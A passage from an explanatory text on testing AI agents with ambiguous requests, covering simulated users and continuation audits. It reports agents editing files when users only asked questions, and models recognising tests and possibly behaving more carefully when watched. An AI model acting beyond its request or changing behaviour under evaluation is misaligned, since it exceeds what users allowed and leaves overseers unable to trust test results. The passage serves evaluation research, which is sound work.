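A test in another language can't reuse the English judgments. A faithful translation may favour a different reading because the word order changes, as it does for the room request in Mandarin. Native speakers should write and judge the requests. The calendars and the scoring program can stay the same, because they record only which rooms the agent booked.

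### Simulated users and models that recognise a test

A test that lets the agent ask questions also needs a way to answer them. *Ambig-SWE* uses a simulated user that answers only from the full report and otherwise replies that it doesn't have the information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that it may still be more cooperative than a real person. It can also identify the files that need changing, which many users could not.

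The simulated user can also misread a question with ambiguous scope, such as "Do you want a room for every interview?", and give an answer that misleads the agent. The developer should give the simulated user the intended bookings, not just the original sentence, and check a sample of its answers by hand. Running the same tasks with some real people would show whether the agent's questions are as clear to them.

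Huang and colleagues record whether the agent asks a question, without simulating a user to answer it. They then use the agent's runs with complete instructions to estimate how much an answer would have helped. This method makes agents easier to compare, but it assumes that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would make full use of it.

A model may also behave more carefully if it recognises that it is being tested. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to prevent this by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through, then had a language model play the user and simulate the results of the agent's commands.

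In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as "why is this slow?", and never requests a change. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A language model scored the sessions, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven. The other three all concerned edits to comments or documents, which the person hadn't counted as changes. The scoring rules for a scope test should settle such cases in advance, for example whether renaming a calendar entry counts as changing it.

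To measure realism, another model compared the sessions with genuine ones and chose which looked more real. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, the originals they came from 43%, and scenarios a model had invented from scratch 29%. In 900 continued sessions, the agents never stated that they were in a test, but in five sessions they expressed a suspicion that they were. These counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

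All of Lim and Neo's sessions were in English and about programming, but the method could also work for office tasks. A developer could take a real session with an assistant, replace the personal details, and add "Book a room for every interview" after several ordinary requests. The calendar would then contain the unrelated entries of a normal working week, and the agent would have fewer clues that the developer is checking how many rooms it books.
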